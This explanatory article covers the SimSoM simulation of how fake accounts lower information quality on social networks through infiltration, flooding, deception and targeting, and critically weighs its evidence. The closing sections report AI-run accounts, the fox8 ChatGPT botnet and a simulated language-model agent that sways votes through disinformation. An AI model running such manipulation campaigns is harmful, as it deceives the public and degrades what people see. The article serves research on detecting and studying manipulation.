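# Filippo Menczer's models of how fake accounts degrade information on social media

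## How the simulated social network works

Filippo Menczer is a computer scientist at Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media who studies how true and false information spreads on social media. He and his colleagues there, Bao Tran Truong, Xiaodan Lou and Alessandro Flammini, built SimSoM, a computer simulation of a social network. They can add fake accounts to it and measure how everyone else's news feed changes.

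Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, explain that researchers can rarely study fake accounts by creating some on a real platform. Exposing real people to harmful content raises ethical problems, and the cost keeps such experiments small. Platforms also give researchers little data, and changes at Twitter (now X) have made access worse. Partly for these reasons, the evidence is still mixed on whether disinformation campaigns on social media can sway elections. A simulation harms nobody, and researchers can run the same network with and without the fake accounts, but every result depends on rules the researchers wrote.

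SimSoM is an agent-based model, a program in which many simple simulated users follow fixed rules while researchers measure the overall outcome. Its users are either authentic accounts, which represent ordinary people and mostly post good material, or inauthentic accounts, which represent accounts that a bad actor runs by hand or through software. Inauthentic accounts post only zero-quality messages, a category that covers disinformation, conspiracy theories and malware.

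The first ancestor of SimSoM had no fake accounts. In *Competition among memes in a world with limited attention*, Weng, Flammini and colleagues (2012) simulated users who pass messages to their neighbours but can attend to only part of what arrives. A few messages went viral and most vanished, even though the model did not make any message better than another. The pattern was much like that on Twitter, where the team had 120 million retweets for comparison, according to Indiana University's announcement, *Whether tweets live or die depends more on network, competition for attention* (2012). In *Limited individual attention and online virality of low-quality information*, Qiu, Oliveira and colleagues (2017) then gave every message a quality and made users prefer the good ones; they retracted the published paper in January 2019. Later that year, *Information Pollution by Social Bots*, by Lou,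 Flammini and Menczer (2019), added bots, which are accounts run by software. The 2024 paper by Truong and colleagues in *PNAS Nexus* extended the model from bots to inauthentic accounts of any kind and replaced the artificial network of users with real follower links from Twitter.

The retraction explains why the model came to include fake accounts. According to Lee's *A Viral Study About Fake News Was Just Retracted*, dozens of news outlets covered the 2017 paper, which had concluded that low-quality messages would be just as likely to go viral as good ones when users were overloaded and had short attention spans. One of the scientists then found errors in the calculations. An editor's note on Akpan's PBS NewsHour story, *Study retracted* (2017), cites a software bug and a discrepancy in the modelling. Menczer told Lee that the team went to the journal's editors on its own initiative.

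Part of the 2017 result still holds. A heavier flow of messages and a shorter attention span weaken the tie between a message's quality and its popularity. In the revised manuscript by Qiu and colleagues, the rank correlation between the two is only about 0.17 (1 would be perfect agreement) once the simulated users differ as much as real ones in how often they post and how far they scroll. But good messages keep a small advantage, and Lou and colleagues state that the model could not make good and bad messages equally popular. It could when they added bots. Bots are therefore a sufficient explanation inside the simulation, but this does not show that they are the cause on real platforms.

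### One time step

Each account in SimSoM has a news feed, which holds the 15 most recent distinct messages shared by the accounts it follows. At each time step, one account becomes active. It posts a new message with probability μ = 0.5, and otherwise reshares one from its feed. The message is added to the feeds of all the account's followers, replacing the oldest item in any feed that is full. Accounts don't unfollow or block each other during a run.

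Both numbers have some basis in data. The value of μ matches the average balance between original posts and reshares in English-language tweets. The 2019 version used 0.75, from a different sample of Twitter accounts. The feed length comes from about ten million scrolling sessions on Tumblr's mobile app over two weeks in 2016. According to the supplement to the preprint (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2023, *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics*), each scroll of at least 500 pixels followed by a stop of at least a second counted as one message viewed.

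When an account reshares, three properties of each message in the feed decide the odds. The probability of picking message m is

P(m) = aₘ·eₘ·rₘ / Σⱼ (aⱼ·eⱼ·rⱼ)

where the sum runs over every message j in the feed. The first factor, a, is the message's appeal, a fixed number from 0 to 1. The second, e, is its engagement: how many times this particular user's friends have shared it. The third, r, is recency, which falls with the time t since the message first entered this feed:

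r(t) = exp(−0.4·t^0.4)

A new message has r = 1. After one unit of time r is 0.67, after ten it is 0.37, and after a hundred it is 0.08, so it falls quickly at first and then slowly. This curve comes from data on how engagement with online news decays. A later share by another friend raises e but does not reset the message's age.

Every message also has a quality, q, from 0 to 1, which stands for accuracy, originality or whatever else makes content valuable. Simulated users cannot see quality, and it does not appear in the formula, so it has no influence on what they reshare. This differs from the 2017 model, where the chance of a reshare was proportional to quality, and from the first model with bots, where the appeal of a human's message equalled its quality. Truong and colleagues describe authentic accounts as intending to consume and share high-quality information, but in the 2024 rules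 that intention affects only what the accounts post.

### Where quality and appeal come from

When an authentic account writes a new message, the program draws its quality from the distribution

P(q) = C·e^(τq), with τ = 10 and C = τ/(e^τ − 1)

which piles up near 1. The mean works out at about 0.9, and fewer than one message in a hundred has a quality below 0.5.

Menczer and his colleagues fitted τ to 110,224 tweets about COVID-19 from 9 to 29 March 2020, each with a link to a news source that the company NewsGuard had rated for reliability. They used the source's rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as the tweet's quality. This measure is workable but crude, because a misleading tweet that links to a respected newspaper gets the newspaper's score. Retweet counts in the same data had a rank correlation of only −0.13 with the ratings, so the researchers treated appeal and quality as independent.

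Appeal follows a distribution that leans the other way:

P(a) = (1 + α)·(1 − a)^α, with α = 4

Most messages have low appeal. The mean is 1/(α + 2), or one sixth when α = 4, and only about 3 per cent of messages have an appeal above 0.5. No dataset measures appeal directly, so Menczer and his colleagues chose this value of α because, without inauthentic accounts, it gives simulated reshare counts with roughly the same broad spread as those of the real COVID-19 tweets. In both cases, many messages get few or no reshares and a few get many.

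However, any α of 1 or more roughly reproduces that spread, according to the supplement to the preprint by Truong and colleagues. The choice of 4 is therefore partly a judgement, and it must affect how much damage bad actors do in SimSoM by posting irresistible content. A message with the maximum appeal of 1 has six times the average authentic appeal at α = 4, compared with three times at α = 1 and twelve times at α = 10.

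The independence of quality and appeal also weakens one of the robustness checks. Truong and colleagues report that their results hold for other feed lengths and other values of μ. The tests in the preprint's supplement cover feeds from 1 to 128 messages and μ from 0.1 to 0.9, but they use a network without inauthentic accounts. In such a network nothing selects for or against quality, so the average should be near 0.9 whatever the feed length or posting rate. The check is valid, but it provides little evidence about whether the harm from fake accounts would change if users scrolled further or posted less.

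### The accounts and their links

The authentic accounts and the connections between them come from a 10 per cent random sample of public tweets from June 2017. The researchers kept users who had shared at least ten links to news sources, including at least one to a source labelled low-quality, and excluded accounts that looked automated. They chose these criteria to get a community that is active and open to misinformation, so the network does not represent Twitter users as a whole.

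Each user has two scores. The partisanship score is the average political leaning of the sources the user shares, from −1 (left) to +1 (right). The misinformation score is the fraction of the user's posts that link to low-credibility sources.

To speed up the simulations, the researchers cut the network down to its densest part, a group of 10,006 accounts that each have at least 94 connections to others in the group (a "k-core" with k = 94). This group was much more tightly knit than the original network, so they deleted links at random until the average number of friends matched the original. This left 1,809,798 follower links, an average of about 180 friends and 180 followers per account. Some accounts are hubs with far more followers than most, and the network splits into two clusters, one liberal and one conservative. For comparison, the researchers also made three shuffled copies of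 the network, one that keeps only the hubs, one that keeps only the clusters, and one that keeps neither.

Truong and colleagues then add inauthentic accounts to the network, equal to 5 per cent of the authentic ones, or about 500. They based this share on a rough estimate of how common bots were on Twitter, and they say the true share is very hard to know. Lou and colleagues had used 10 per cent. In the model, adding inauthentic accounts has the same effect on quality as raising the chance that authentic accounts follow each one. The researchers vary that chance widely, so the exact share matters less.

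The inauthentic accounts form a small artificial network. The network starts with four accounts that all follow one another, and each new account follows three others. The new account chooses the first at random. For each of the other two, it is equally likely to follow a random friend of the first account or another account chosen at random. This procedure produces hubs and triangles of connected accounts, as in real networks. The inauthentic accounts reshare one another's messages but never follow or reshare authentic users, so everything they reshare has a quality of zero.

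### Measuring the damage

At any time t, the quality of the whole system is the plain average over every message in every authentic user's feed:

Q(t) = (1/σN) · Σ q

with N = 10,006 users and σ = 15 feed positions each. The program keeps a running average of this number, in which the old value has a weight of 0.8 and the newest measurement a weight of 0.2. The run stops once that running average changes by less than one part in ten thousand from one step to the next. The researchers repeat each set-up ten times from different random starting conditions and average the final values. They then divide by the result for the same network without inauthentic accounts. The outcome is the relative quality, where 1 means no damage.

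A relative quality of 0.7 means that, on average, about 70 per cent of the positions in ordinary users' feeds hold messages that authentic accounts wrote and about 30 per cent hold messages from inauthentic ones. This is because quality has no effect on which authentic messages spread, so their average quality is about 0.9 in every run, while messages from inauthentic accounts count as 0. Relative quality does not measure what users believe.

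### The three tactics

Infiltration, γ, is the probability that any given authentic account follows any given inauthentic account. The researchers try values from 0.0001 to 0.1, with 0.01 as the default. Because this probability applies to every such pair of accounts, even a small value can produce many links. At γ = 0.01, an inauthentic account has about 100 authentic followers, and an authentic user follows about five of the 500 inauthentic accounts alongside some 180 authentic ones. Nearly every authentic user follows at least one inauthentic account, since the chance of following none is 0.99 to the power 500, or less than 1 per cent. At γ = 0.1, the typical user follows about 50 inauthentic accounts, more than a fifth of all the accounts that user follows.

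Deception, φ, is the probability that an inauthentic account's message has the maximum appeal, a = 1. Otherwise, the program draws the message's appeal from the same distribution it uses for authentic messages. By default, φ = 0, so inauthentic accounts' messages are as appealing on average as authentic ones.

In SimSoM, flooding (θ) is the number of times an inauthentic account shares a message, from 1 (no flooding) to 64. A feed lists each message only once, so 64 shares give it an engagement count of 64, as if many people had shared it.

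A fourth tactic, targeting, has no strength parameter of its own. Each inauthentic account still gets the same number of authentic followers on average, but some users are more likely than others to follow it. The researchers make a user's chance of following proportional to their follower count, misinformation score, strength of partisanship, or liberal or conservative leaning.

An invented feed with three messages instead of 15 can illustrate how deception and flooding affect one decision. Two messages come from authentic accounts and the third from an inauthentic account that uses neither tactic.

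| Message | Appeal a | Engagement e | Recency r | a·e·r | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, authentic | 0.30 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.402 | 67% |
| B, authentic | 0.10 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 17% |
| C, inauthentic | 0.15 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.101 | 17% |

C has one chance in six, no better than its modest appeal deserves. Now give it the maximum appeal, a = 1, and leave the rest alone. Its product rises to 0.67, the total to 1.17, and its chance to 57 per cent. So even "irresistible" content, as the authors call it, can lose to an ordinary message that two friends have shared. If the bad actor floods instead, with a back at 0.15 and θ = 64, the product becomes 0.15 × 64 × 0.67 = 6.43 out of a total of 6.93, and C wins 93 per cent of the time. With both tactics together the figure is 99 per cent. (All of these apply only when the user reshares, which is half the time.)

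Flooding looks far stronger than deception in this example, which covers only the first step of the spread. Engagement counts shares by a user's own friends. If the user reshares C, a follower who does not also follow the inauthentic account sees a message with an engagement of 1, not 64, because only one friend has shared it, once. The message's appeal stays the same at every reshare. By the paper's definitions, flooding therefore helps junk get reshared by the inauthentic accounts' followers, while deception also helps it at every later reshare. The odds in a single feed don't show which of the two does more harm across 10,006 users.

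## What each manipulation tactic does to information quality

### Infiltration, flooding and deception

Flooding and deception do roughly equal harm across the whole network, although flooding looked far stronger in the single invented feed. Truong and colleagues first varied one tactic at a time. For infiltration, they raised γ from 0.0001 to 0.1 with no flooding or deception. For the other two tactics, they held γ at 0.01 and raised either θ from 1 to 64 for flooding or φ from 0 to 1 for deception. They then varied the tactics in pairs and ran all three together at full strength. The table gives the relative quality at the top of each range.

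| Tactics at full strength | γ | θ | φ | Relative quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | less than 50% |
| Flooding | 0.01 | 64 | 0 | less than 70% |
| Deception | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | about 70% |
| Flooding and deception | 0.01 | 64 | 1 | less than 70% |
| Infiltration and flooding | 0.1 | 64 | 0 | 40% |
| Infiltration and deception | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| All three | 0.1 | 64 | 1 | 30% |

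Junk fills four or five of the 15 places in an average feed when fake accounts use flooding or deception alone, and ten or eleven when they use all three tactics.

Combining flooding with deception adds little when γ is 0.01. The invented feed suggests one reason, since flooding alone already produced 93 per cent of the reshares there and extra appeal could add little. The effect of flooding also seems to level off on its own. Truong and colleagues reported the same percentages in their 2023 preprint, where θ went only to 32, so doubling the maximum made no visible difference. The comparison is loose, though, because the preprint defined θ as the ratio of exposure between inauthentic and authentic content, while the published paper defines it as a number of shares.

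### Whether infiltration is the worst tactic

The published paper calls infiltration the most harmful tactic, and Menczer has repeated this for general readers. In *How foreign operations are manipulating social media to influence your views* (October 2024), he called it the most effective of the three tactics. In *Swarms of AI bots can sway people*, an essay republished by Stuff in 2026, he went further and called it "by far the most effective". The simulations support a narrower claim.

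An infiltration of 10 per cent is larger than it sounds because it applies separately to each of the 500 or so inauthentic accounts. The figures in the next table are calculated from the paper's parameters (10,006 authentic users with about 180 authentic friends each), not taken from the simulations.

| γ | Authentic followers per inauthentic account | Inauthentic accounts each user follows | Users following at least one | Inauthentic share of a typical user's friends |
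|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.03% |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.5 | 39% | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 5 | 99% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 50 | practically all | 22% |

At γ = 0.1, an inauthentic account has more than five times as many authentic followers as the average real user. Truong and colleagues write that bad actors can do drastic harm when "only a small fraction of the community" follows them. Only a small fraction follows each inauthentic account, but the 500 accounts together have about half a million authentic followers, counting repeats, and almost everyone in the community follows dozens of them. Extra accounts work like extra followers in the model, so a bad actor could expect a similar result from 5,000 accounts with 100 followers each, though that would be one fake account for every two real people.

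The ranges of the three tactics also have no common unit. Raising γ from 0.01 to 0.1 means winning about 450,000 more follows from real users, while raising θ from 1 to 64 means having software share each message 63 more times. The model doesn't include the effort these changes require, so it can't be used to determine which tactic does the most damage for a given effort.

Another problem with the single-tactic tests is that running flooding and deception at γ = 0.01 largely settled the ranking in advance. Authentic accounts write a new message half the time they are active, and neither tactic changes that. At γ = 0.01, about 97 per cent of a typical user's friends are authentic. If all accounts are equally active, nearly half the posts arriving in that user's feed are new and authentic, whatever the bad actors do. Relative quality therefore could not fall much below 50 per cent, even if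 every reshare were junk. Flooding and deception had almost no chance of matching the "less than 50%" that infiltration reached at γ = 0.1.

The combined tests allow a fairer comparison because they show the effect of a tenfold rise in infiltration while other tactics stay at full strength. That rise lowers relative quality from just under 70 per cent to 40 with maximum flooding, from about 70 to 40 with full deception, and from just under 70 to 30 with both. These are losses of roughly 30 to 40 points. Adding both flooding and deception to infiltration at γ = 0.1 lowers quality from somewhere below 50 per cent to 30, a loss of less than 20 points.

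Infiltration still ranks first within the ranges tested, since a tenfold rise in it does more damage than the most extreme flooding and deception can add at high infiltration. The other two tactics also depend on it, because at γ = 0 the inauthentic accounts have no authentic followers, and no amount of flooding or appeal gets their messages into authentic users' feeds. The tests don't establish that infiltration is the best use of a bad actor's time, or that it would still rank first if flooding and deception had started from a larger following.

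### The apparent threshold at 1 per cent

Infiltration had a more dramatic effect in an earlier version of the model. In *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (2019, revised by April 2020), Lou, Flammini and Menczer found that quality dropped abruptly near γ = 1 per cent. The diversity of messages in circulation and the tendency of better messages to become more popular also fell sharply at that point. Above 1 per cent, quality was already so low that deception made little difference.

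The 1 per cent threshold is specific to the 2020 draft's network and does not carry over to the 2024 model. The draft used an artificial network of 10,000 humans, who each followed only three other humans, and added 1,000 bots. By the same kind of calculation as before, a human at γ = 0.01 followed about ten bots and three people, so bots made up roughly 77 per cent of that user's friends. In the 2024 network, 1 per cent infiltration gives a share of 2.7 per cent, and even γ = 1, with every user following every inauthentic account, would raise it only to about 74 per cent. The sudden drop in the draft probably marks the range where bots came to outnumber the humans each user followed, since the two are equal at about 0.3 per cent infiltration.

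The draft's findings on infiltration versus deception are also hard to compare with the later ones. Its deception parameter ran from 1 to 10, and raising it made bot messages more attractive and human messages less so. In that version, a human message's quality equalled its attractiveness, so more deception also lowered the average quality of human messages, from one third to one twelfth. Some of the harm the draft attributed to deception therefore came from how it defined quality. Truong and colleagues fixed this in 2024 by making quality and appeal independent.

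### Why hubs matter and clusters do not

Truong and colleagues ran the same attack on the original network and on the three shuffled copies to find out whether hubs or political clusters make the network vulnerable. Networks with hubs ended up with significantly lower relative quality than networks without them, whether or not they also had clusters (p < 0.001 in both comparisons). Clusters made no significant difference.

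In the model, users in the liberal and conservative clusters are equally likely to follow inauthentic accounts, so junk enters both clusters at the same rate, and neither cluster improves or worsens the quality of information in the other.

Hubs lower information quality because authentic posts crowd each other out of their feeds. In this network, accounts with many followers also tend to follow many others (the rank correlation is 0.9), so hubs receive many authentic posts. These compete for the 15 places in each feed, and new arrivals soon push them out. The users who could pass a good message to the largest audience therefore have it in view for the shortest time. Junk is crowded out less because the followers of inauthentic accounts are spread evenly over the network.

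Inauthentic accounts make up a larger share of friends for users who follow few people. For example, at γ = 0.1, suppose one hypothetical user has 40 authentic friends and another has 320. Each also follows about 50 inauthentic accounts, since that number doesn't depend on how many friends a user has. Inauthentic accounts are then 56 per cent of the first user's friends and 14 per cent of the second's, an average of 35 per cent. If both users had 180 authentic friends, the average would be 22 per cent. Relative quality gives every user's feed equal weight, so users with few friends can lower the average considerably. This may also explain why the three tactics together reduce relative quality to 30 per cent, below the floor of about 39 per cent that the calculation about fresh authentic posts gives for a user with 180 authentic friends.

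### Choosing whom to target

In the simulations, inauthentic accounts do less overall damage when they target hubs than when users follow them at random, even if hubs make the network more vulnerable. With about 1,000 authentic followers per inauthentic account in every case, Truong and colleagues found significantly higher relative quality than under random following when the inauthentic accounts targeted hubs, habitual sharers of misinformation, liberals or conservatives (p < 0.0001).

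This happens mostly because feeds are short. When the chance of following an inauthentic account is proportional to a user's own follower count, someone with 540 followers ends up following roughly 150 of the 500 inauthentic accounts, and someone with 18 followers ends up following about five. The first user's feed fills with junk, and new junk then mostly displaces other junk. A hub can still reshare what it sees to a large audience, but it shares only one message at a time, and most of the junk disappears from its feed before the hub can reshare it. Most users have few followers and see much less junk.

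Targeting by political leaning fails in a similar way. Liberals and conservatives form dense clusters with fewer links between them, so junk aimed at one cluster circulates there, goes stale quickly and largely spares the other. Truong and colleagues also tried targeting strong partisans of either side, but do not single this out as a significant improvement on random following. Their explanation gives little reason to expect much effect, because strong partisans are found in both clusters and so neither is spared.

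These results are averages over the whole community. Targeted users are worse off than they would be under random following. A bad actor who wants to reach as many people as possible should not be selective, but targeting can still serve one who wants to mislead a particular group, such as conservatives before a primary election, even if liberals' feeds stay clean. According to the paper, targeting backfires only if the aim is to spread content across the full community.

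The targeting result also comes from a single level of infiltration, γ = 0.1, which is ten times the default. Truong and colleagues used this level because the choice of target made a significant difference only when infiltration was high enough.

In the abstract of the model's first version, from July 2019, Lou and colleagues state without qualification that targeting random users does more damage than targeting hubs. By the 2020 draft, they had found that the comparison depends on the level of infiltration, γ. Below about 1 per cent, targeting hubs was slightly worse for the network than random following, and above that it was less harmful. The posting rate also mattered. When simulated users wrote new messages only a quarter of the time and reshared existing ones the rest of the time, hubs had more opportunity to amplify junk, and targeting them did more harm. At the draft's usual setting,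 with new messages three quarters of the time, the choice of target hardly mattered until infiltration passed 1 per cent. The 2024 model uses a rate of one half.

The draft also used a version of the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, to measure how low-quality messages were distributed across feeds. They were heavily concentrated in the hubs' feeds under hub targeting, but spread evenly under random following. This supports the explanation that Truong and colleagues later gave. It also suggests why a small campaign might do better to target hubs. A campaign with few followers doesn't come close to filling any hub's feed with junk, so each extra message still has a fair chance of being reshared to a large audience. Real campaigns may well be this small. Truong and colleagues leave the case of an attacker with limited resources to future work, and until someone tests it, the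 advice that bad actors needn't target influencers applies only to campaigns that already have a very large following.

### How far the messages travel

Average quality describes the messages in feeds at the end of a run. Truong and colleagues also reconstructed cascades to see how individual messages spread. A reshare cascade is the tree of accounts that passed a message on, starting with its author. An exposure cascade is the tree of accounts that had the message in their feed while they were active, whether or not they reshared it. When several of an account's friends had shared the same message, the program picked one of them at random as the source, which can change the shape of a tree but not its size.

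Higher infiltration enlarged the reshare cascades of low-quality messages more than any other tactic did, though greater appeal also enlarged them. This comparison is biased towards infiltration even more than the one for average quality, because the researchers tested flooding and deception here at γ = 0.001. At that level, an inauthentic account has about ten authentic followers, and most users follow none of the 500 inauthentic accounts. The cascades also include reshares by other inauthentic accounts, so a large one may not come entirely from real people who were fooled.

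Exposure cascades were about ten times the size of reshare cascades. The ratio isn't constant, because exposures grow more slowly than reshares as a message spreads. For reshare cascades of between 10 and 1,000 accounts, the relation is approximately

s_v ∝ s_r^ν

where s_v is the number of exposures and s_r the number of reshares. The exponent ν was 0.80 for low-quality messages and 0.56 for high-quality ones, each within 0.01. If ν were 1, doubling the reshares would double the exposures. With these exponents, doubling the reshares of a low-quality message multiplies its exposures by about 1.74, and for a high-quality message the factor is 1.47. Over the whole range, from 10 reshares to 1,000, exposures grow about 40-fold for low-quality messages and 13-fold for high-quality ones.

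These figures come from runs at γ = 0.01 with no flooding or deception, and Truong and colleagues report similar results at other levels of infiltration. Junk therefore gains audience faster as it spreads, even when it is no more appealing than anything else. Truong and colleagues do not test why, but overlapping audiences are a plausible reason. An authentic message travels between users who tend to have friends in common, so later reshares often reach people who have already seen it. The followers of an inauthentic account are scattered at random, so a reshare by one of them is more likely to reach someone new.

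## How far the findings apply to real platforms and AI-run accounts

### Patterns the model reproduces

The argument that SimSoM resembles a real platform relies largely on two 2018 studies of Twitter. Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral traced about 126,000 cascades of fact-checked stories and found that false stories were 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted than true ones. Chengcheng Shao, Menczer and colleagues studied 14 million tweets that linked to 400,000 articles, and found that articles from low-credibility sources were about as popular as those from fact-checkers. Likely bots made up 6 per cent of the accounts in their data but posted 31 per cent of the tweets linking to low-credibility articles. Truong and colleagues say their model is consistent with both studies, which they take as a sign that it balances realism and generality reasonably well.

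The two studies reach different conclusions about how popular bad information is, partly because they define it differently, and the model can match either of them. In the 2020 draft, Lou and colleagues found that good and bad messages were equally popular in the model when infiltration and deception were low, and that bad messages were more popular when one or both were raised. They present this flexibility as a strength, but it also means that neither study could have counted against the model. In a stricter test, researchers would set γ and φ using one set of data and then predict something they had not yet seen. The match to the overall distribution of reshare counts is even weaker evidence, because the team chose the appeal distribution to produce it.

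Lou and colleagues also checked the model against how bots amplify articles on Twitter. In the Twitter data, the number of human tweets about a low-credibility article, V_h, grew faster than the number of bot tweets, V_b. They described this as V_h = V_b^η with η above 1, and found no such effect for fact-checking articles. For the simulation, they estimated η as log V_h / log V_b, which also came out above 1. But when bots post more than once, that ratio exceeds 1 whenever humans post more than bots do, even if the growth is linear. If humans always posted twice as much as bots, for example, the ratio would be 1.30 at ten bot posts and 1.10 at a thousand. The simulated example they plot also uses γ = 0.5, where a typical user follows about 500 bots and three people.

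Lou and colleagues write that it is hard to imagine ethical experiments that could validate the model's predictions. That is true of experiments with harmful content, but researchers can test how harmless messages spread, as Bjarke Mønsted and colleagues did in an experiment published in 2017, in which a team of Twitter bots spread friendly hashtags to real users. Researchers can also compare a simulation with what happened after someone removed accounts. *If It Looks Like a User* (2026) describes SimSoM and says that existing simulators rely on stylised settings and that researchers rarely check them against real interventions. The paper presents a newer simulator that takes its settings from data. Its developers compared the output with empirical results on removing selected accounts, a kind of test that SimSoM has not yet passed.

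### Novelty or fake accounts

Vosoughi and his co-authors thought novelty explained why false news spread further. False stories differed more than true ones from what users had recently seen, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. The researchers used software to identify bots, and their main conclusions held whether or not they included the bots' activity. Bots seemed to speed up true and false stories equally, so the difference in spread had to come from human users.

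Truong and colleagues dispute this on two grounds. One is that an analysis that removes the cascades bots started may still include cascades that bots helped spread. This is a fair point, because Twitter's data link each retweet to the original author, not to the account where the retweeter found it, so researchers have to infer how the tweet spread. Bot detection also makes mistakes.

The other ground is the simulation, in which high infiltration enlarged the cascades of junk more than greater appeal did. Truong and colleagues take this to suggest that novelty may not be the main explanation. This is much less convincing, because the cascade tests favoured infiltration. SimSoM also has almost no false stories from ordinary users, so it can barely represent the case the novelty explanation is about, in which a real person starts a false story and other real people find it surprising.

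In 2021, Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the Twitter cascades and found that false and true stories spread in nearly the same shapes when they compared cascades of equal size. This fits the idea that false stories are more appealing, so each exposure is more likely to produce a retweet, but it doesn't rule out that fake accounts also helped them spread. Measuring how much each contributes would require real cascades in which researchers could identify the fake accounts at every step.

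### What the model leaves out

In SimSoM, a message can reach a user only through an account that the user follows, but many platforms now fill feeds with recommended posts from strangers. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that this could change how well each tactic works and leave the question to future work. They defend the model by saying that appeal, engagement and recency matter to feed algorithms generally. But those three factors only determine how messages rank within a feed, while recommendations change which messages can enter it. On a platform that recommends popular posts to strangers, a fake account with no real followers could still gain an audience if other fake accounts inflated its engagement. Recommendations therefore cast the most doubt on the finding that infiltration matters most, and flooding might well matter more than it does in the model.

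Simulated users also all choose what to reshare by the same rule. Truong and colleagues accept that real users' decisions are more complex and suggest that language models might simulate them. Real people can differ greatly in how much they share. In 2024, Sahar Baribi-Bartov and colleagues found that 0.3 per cent of a large panel of registered US voters on Twitter had shared 80 per cent of the panel's fake news during the 2020 election. These "supersharers" seemed to be real people who retweeted persistently by hand. Truong and colleagues cite that study as an example of flooding, but only inauthentic accounts flood in SimSoM, so all the harm in the model comes from fake accounts, including the kind that enthusiastic real users cause on actual platforms.

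SimSoM also assumes that one exposure can be enough to spread a message, which researchers call simple contagion. In complex contagion, people need to see something from several sources before they pass it on. Truong and colleagues defend simple contagion with earlier models and data, including Juul and Ugander's work, but concede that complex contagion may matter for some harmful content. In a hashtag experiment by Mønsted and colleagues, complex contagion described the results better. SimSoM includes some reinforcement, since each friend who shares a message adds to its engagement. If people needed more reinforcement than that, fake accounts would probably be less effective with followers scattered at random, because few users would see the same junk from several friends. Targeting one tight cluster might then work better, contrary to the model's result.

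The network was built from tweets in June 2017, but its age is a smaller problem. Truong and colleagues argue that hubs, clusters and political sorting have appeared consistently across years and platforms. They also defend keeping the links fixed during a run, citing evidence that people unfollow slowly. That answers the objection that users change their own links, but platforms also delete accounts. Meta (2026) reported that it took action against 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025. SimSoM does not include moderation, so its results describe a campaign that runs without interruption.

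Meta also estimated that fake accounts were about 5 per cent of Facebook's daily active people in that quarter, up from 4 per cent in the previous one. This happens to equal the share in SimSoM, but Meta's figure covers fake accounts of every kind, including spammers and scammers, while the fake accounts in SimSoM all post junk to the same community of 10,006 people.

### Who sees fake accounts' posts

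By default, every authentic user in SimSoM is equally likely to follow each fake account, but real exposure is far more concentrated. In 2023, Gregory Eady and colleagues published a study of about 1,500 Americans who had answered surveys during the 2016 election campaign and whose Twitter accounts the researchers could examine. They counted how many posts from Russian influence accounts could have appeared in each person's feed. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposures, and strong Republicans were exposed the most. Posts from ordinary news media and politicians far outnumbered the Russian ones.

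For comparison, at γ = 0.01 the average SimSoM user follows five fake accounts, and the 1 per cent of users who follow the most fake accounts follow about 12 each. Their links make up only a little over 2 per cent of all follow links to fake accounts.

This difference greatly affects average quality. Suppose 1 per cent of SimSoM's users had 70 per cent of the junk in their feeds. Each feed holds only 15 messages, so even if those users' feeds contained nothing else, junk could fill at most 0.01/0.70, or 1.4 per cent, of all the places in the network. Relative quality would stay above 98 per cent. The large average losses in the simulations therefore depend on junk reaching nearly everyone. This calculation isn't an estimate for Twitter, where some people read far more than others and so have more exposures of every kind.

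Truong and colleagues could reply that SimSoM represents a community already open to misinformation, not Twitter as a whole. They cite Eady and colleagues as evidence that influence operations mainly affect specific vulnerable communities. Within such a community, following might be more evenly spread. This is a reasonable defence, but it would limit the claimed 30 or 60 per cent loss in quality to the feeds of a small fringe, rather than the "online public square" in the paper's title.

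Ceren Budak and colleagues made a broader version of this argument in *Nature* in 2024. They reviewed behavioural research on online misinformation and concluded that average exposure to false and inflammatory content is low, and that most of it goes to a narrow fringe of people who are strongly motivated to look for it. SimSoM doesn't model this motivation. Its users follow fake accounts by chance, or with a probability that depends on a trait such as partisanship. Serious harm can still come from a small group, so the review doesn't show that fake accounts are harmless. But with exposure this concentrated, average feed quality is a poor measure of that harm, because it gives very little weight to a badly affected fringe.

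### Worse feeds and changed beliefs

Relative quality doesn't measure belief. Truong and colleagues say they study only how fake accounts suppress quality, not how they might push a community towards a particular opinion. The simulations therefore can't establish the claim in the headline of Menczer's 2026 essay, *Swarms of AI bots can sway people*.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting behaviour. Christopher Bail and colleagues had reached a similar result in 2020 for Americans who interacted with such accounts in late 2017. These studies are better evidence about persuasion than any version of SimSoM. But exposure was concentrated among a few people, and one per cent of a 1,500-person sample is 15 people, far too few to establish whether very heavy exposure changes minds. Both studies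 also concern Russian accounts on one platform, before convincing AI-written text was cheap to produce.

Some newer simulations include opinions. *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation* (2024) uses language models to play voters who post on a simulated version of the social network Mastodon and choose between two candidates, Bradley and Bill. In one run with 20 agents, the researchers gave one agent the goal of winning votes for Bill through manipulation, including disinformation. Bradley's lead largely disappeared within five rounds. Unlike SimSoM, this simulation models how posts affect votes, but the result depends on how readily language models change their stated preferences when other language models argue with them. People may change theirs much less readily. Twenty agents are also too few for hubs, fringes or long cascades to form.

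### What AI changes

Menczer had studied AI-run accounts before the 2024 paper. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, first released in 2023, Kai-Cheng Yang and Menczer described 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts. They called the network fox8, after one of the dubious websites it promoted. The accounts followed, replied to and retweeted one another, and many of their posts were about cryptocurrency. Yang and Menczer found them because some had posted ChatGPT's refusals by mistake, including the phrase "as an AI language model". Tools for detecting AI-written text could not reliably distinguish the accounts from human ones. The discovery depended on the operators' carelessness, so it is little help in estimating how many careful networks existed.

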